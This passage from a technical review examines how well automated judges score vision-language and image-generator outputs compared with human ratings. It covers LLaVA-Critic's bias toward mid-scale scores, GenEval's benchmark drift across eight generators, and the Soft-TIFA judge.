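(The abstract gives about 40% to 70% for the range of tasks, apparently because it divides the widths by five instead of four.)

An interval that covers 88% of the scale gives almost no information about a single answer. Kumar and colleagues argue that judges can rank answers without being able to score them, citing charts, where the correlation is the highest of the 14 tasks but the interval is still wide. The paper's title overstates this, because a correlation of 0.51 also leaves many pairs of answers in the wrong order. A wide interval for one answer doesn't imply a wide one for a system's average over hundreds of answers.

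The judges' scores also tended toward the middle of the scale. On average, LLaVA-Critic scored about 1.7 points above the human rating on answers that people had rated 1, and about 0.7 points below it on those rated 5. This would shrink the gaps between systems' scores. Part of the pattern may come from the human ratings, though. Only one person rated each answer, so some of the 1s and 5s were probably mistakes, and even a perfect judge would score those answers closer to the middle.

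Kumar and colleagues conclude that the task and the quality of the labels matter more than the judge. The intervals for captions support this, since several people had rated each caption and the task was the same throughout. But the choice of judge can still matter a great deal even when the labels are good. LLaVA-Critic's scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the caption ratings, while those of Phi-4-reasoning-vision, a larger model, had a correlation of only 0.13 with the same ratings.

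### When the systems change and the judge doesn't

A check against people applies to the systems in the sample. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) showed what can happen when newer systems arrive. The original GenEval, a popular benchmark of image generators, has 553 short prompts such as "a dining table". Its judge combines an object detector trained on ordinary photographs with CLIP, which identifies colours, and does not use a VLM. When GenEval came out, its verdicts matched people's on 83% of images.

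Kamath and colleagues had three people check each image from eight generators released over about three years. The table shows the share of each generator's images that passed, roughly in order of release.

| Generator | GenEval's judge | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
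| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

The errors affect the ranking as well as the scores. People rank Gemini first, but GenEval's judge ranks it third, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel. Papers often report gains of 2 or 3 points on this benchmark, far less than the judge's error for recent generators.

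Kamath and colleagues call this *benchmark drift* and attribute it to changes in the images. In one example, the detector finds the dining table in an image generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but labels the one in Bagel's image as a bench.

Part of the growing difference arises because an imperfect judge tends to underrate good systems. With s fixed at 0.87 and f at 0.14, the formula for the expected score reproduces GenEval's results for six of the eight generators to within 2 points. For those six, the judge's error rates stayed the same while the images improved, and the correction would recover the human scores fairly well.

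The other two are Flux and Gemini. At these rates Gemini would have scored 82, not 75.4, so the judge's hit rate for it must be lower, about 0.80. The lower hit rate accounts for roughly 7 of the 17.7 points. These 7 points are the more serious problem because they put Gemini in the wrong place, and a correction based on the older generators wouldn't remove them.

The drift also made the generators seem to have more room for improvement than they did. When the generators worked from longer, rewritten prompts, people passed 96.7% of Gemini's images, while GenEval's judge passed 82.1%. A developer who saw only the second figure would think Gemini still failed on almost a fifth of the prompts.

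*EPIC* (2026), which describes a method for making generators follow prompts more closely, includes a smaller audit. GenEval's judge had failed 227 of the method's images, and GPT-5.5 passed 190 of them. This fits the human results, but the audit could only raise the score because it didn't recheck images that had passed, as a fair audit would. It also used GPT-5.5, which may be lenient, instead of people.

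Kamath and colleagues built a harder benchmark with a new judge, Soft-TIFA. It has Qwen3-VL-8B answer separate questions about each object, attribute and relation in the prompt, then combines the model's probabilities. Given one image that people accepted and one that they rejected, Soft-TIFA scores the accepted image higher 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore, which asks a single question about the whole prompt. Kamath and colleagues expect separate questions to be less prone to drift, but they don't guarantee it and recommend continual audits. A benchmark builder would therefore need to have people label a new sample whenever a new kind of generator is added, because error rates measured on earlier generators may not apply to it.
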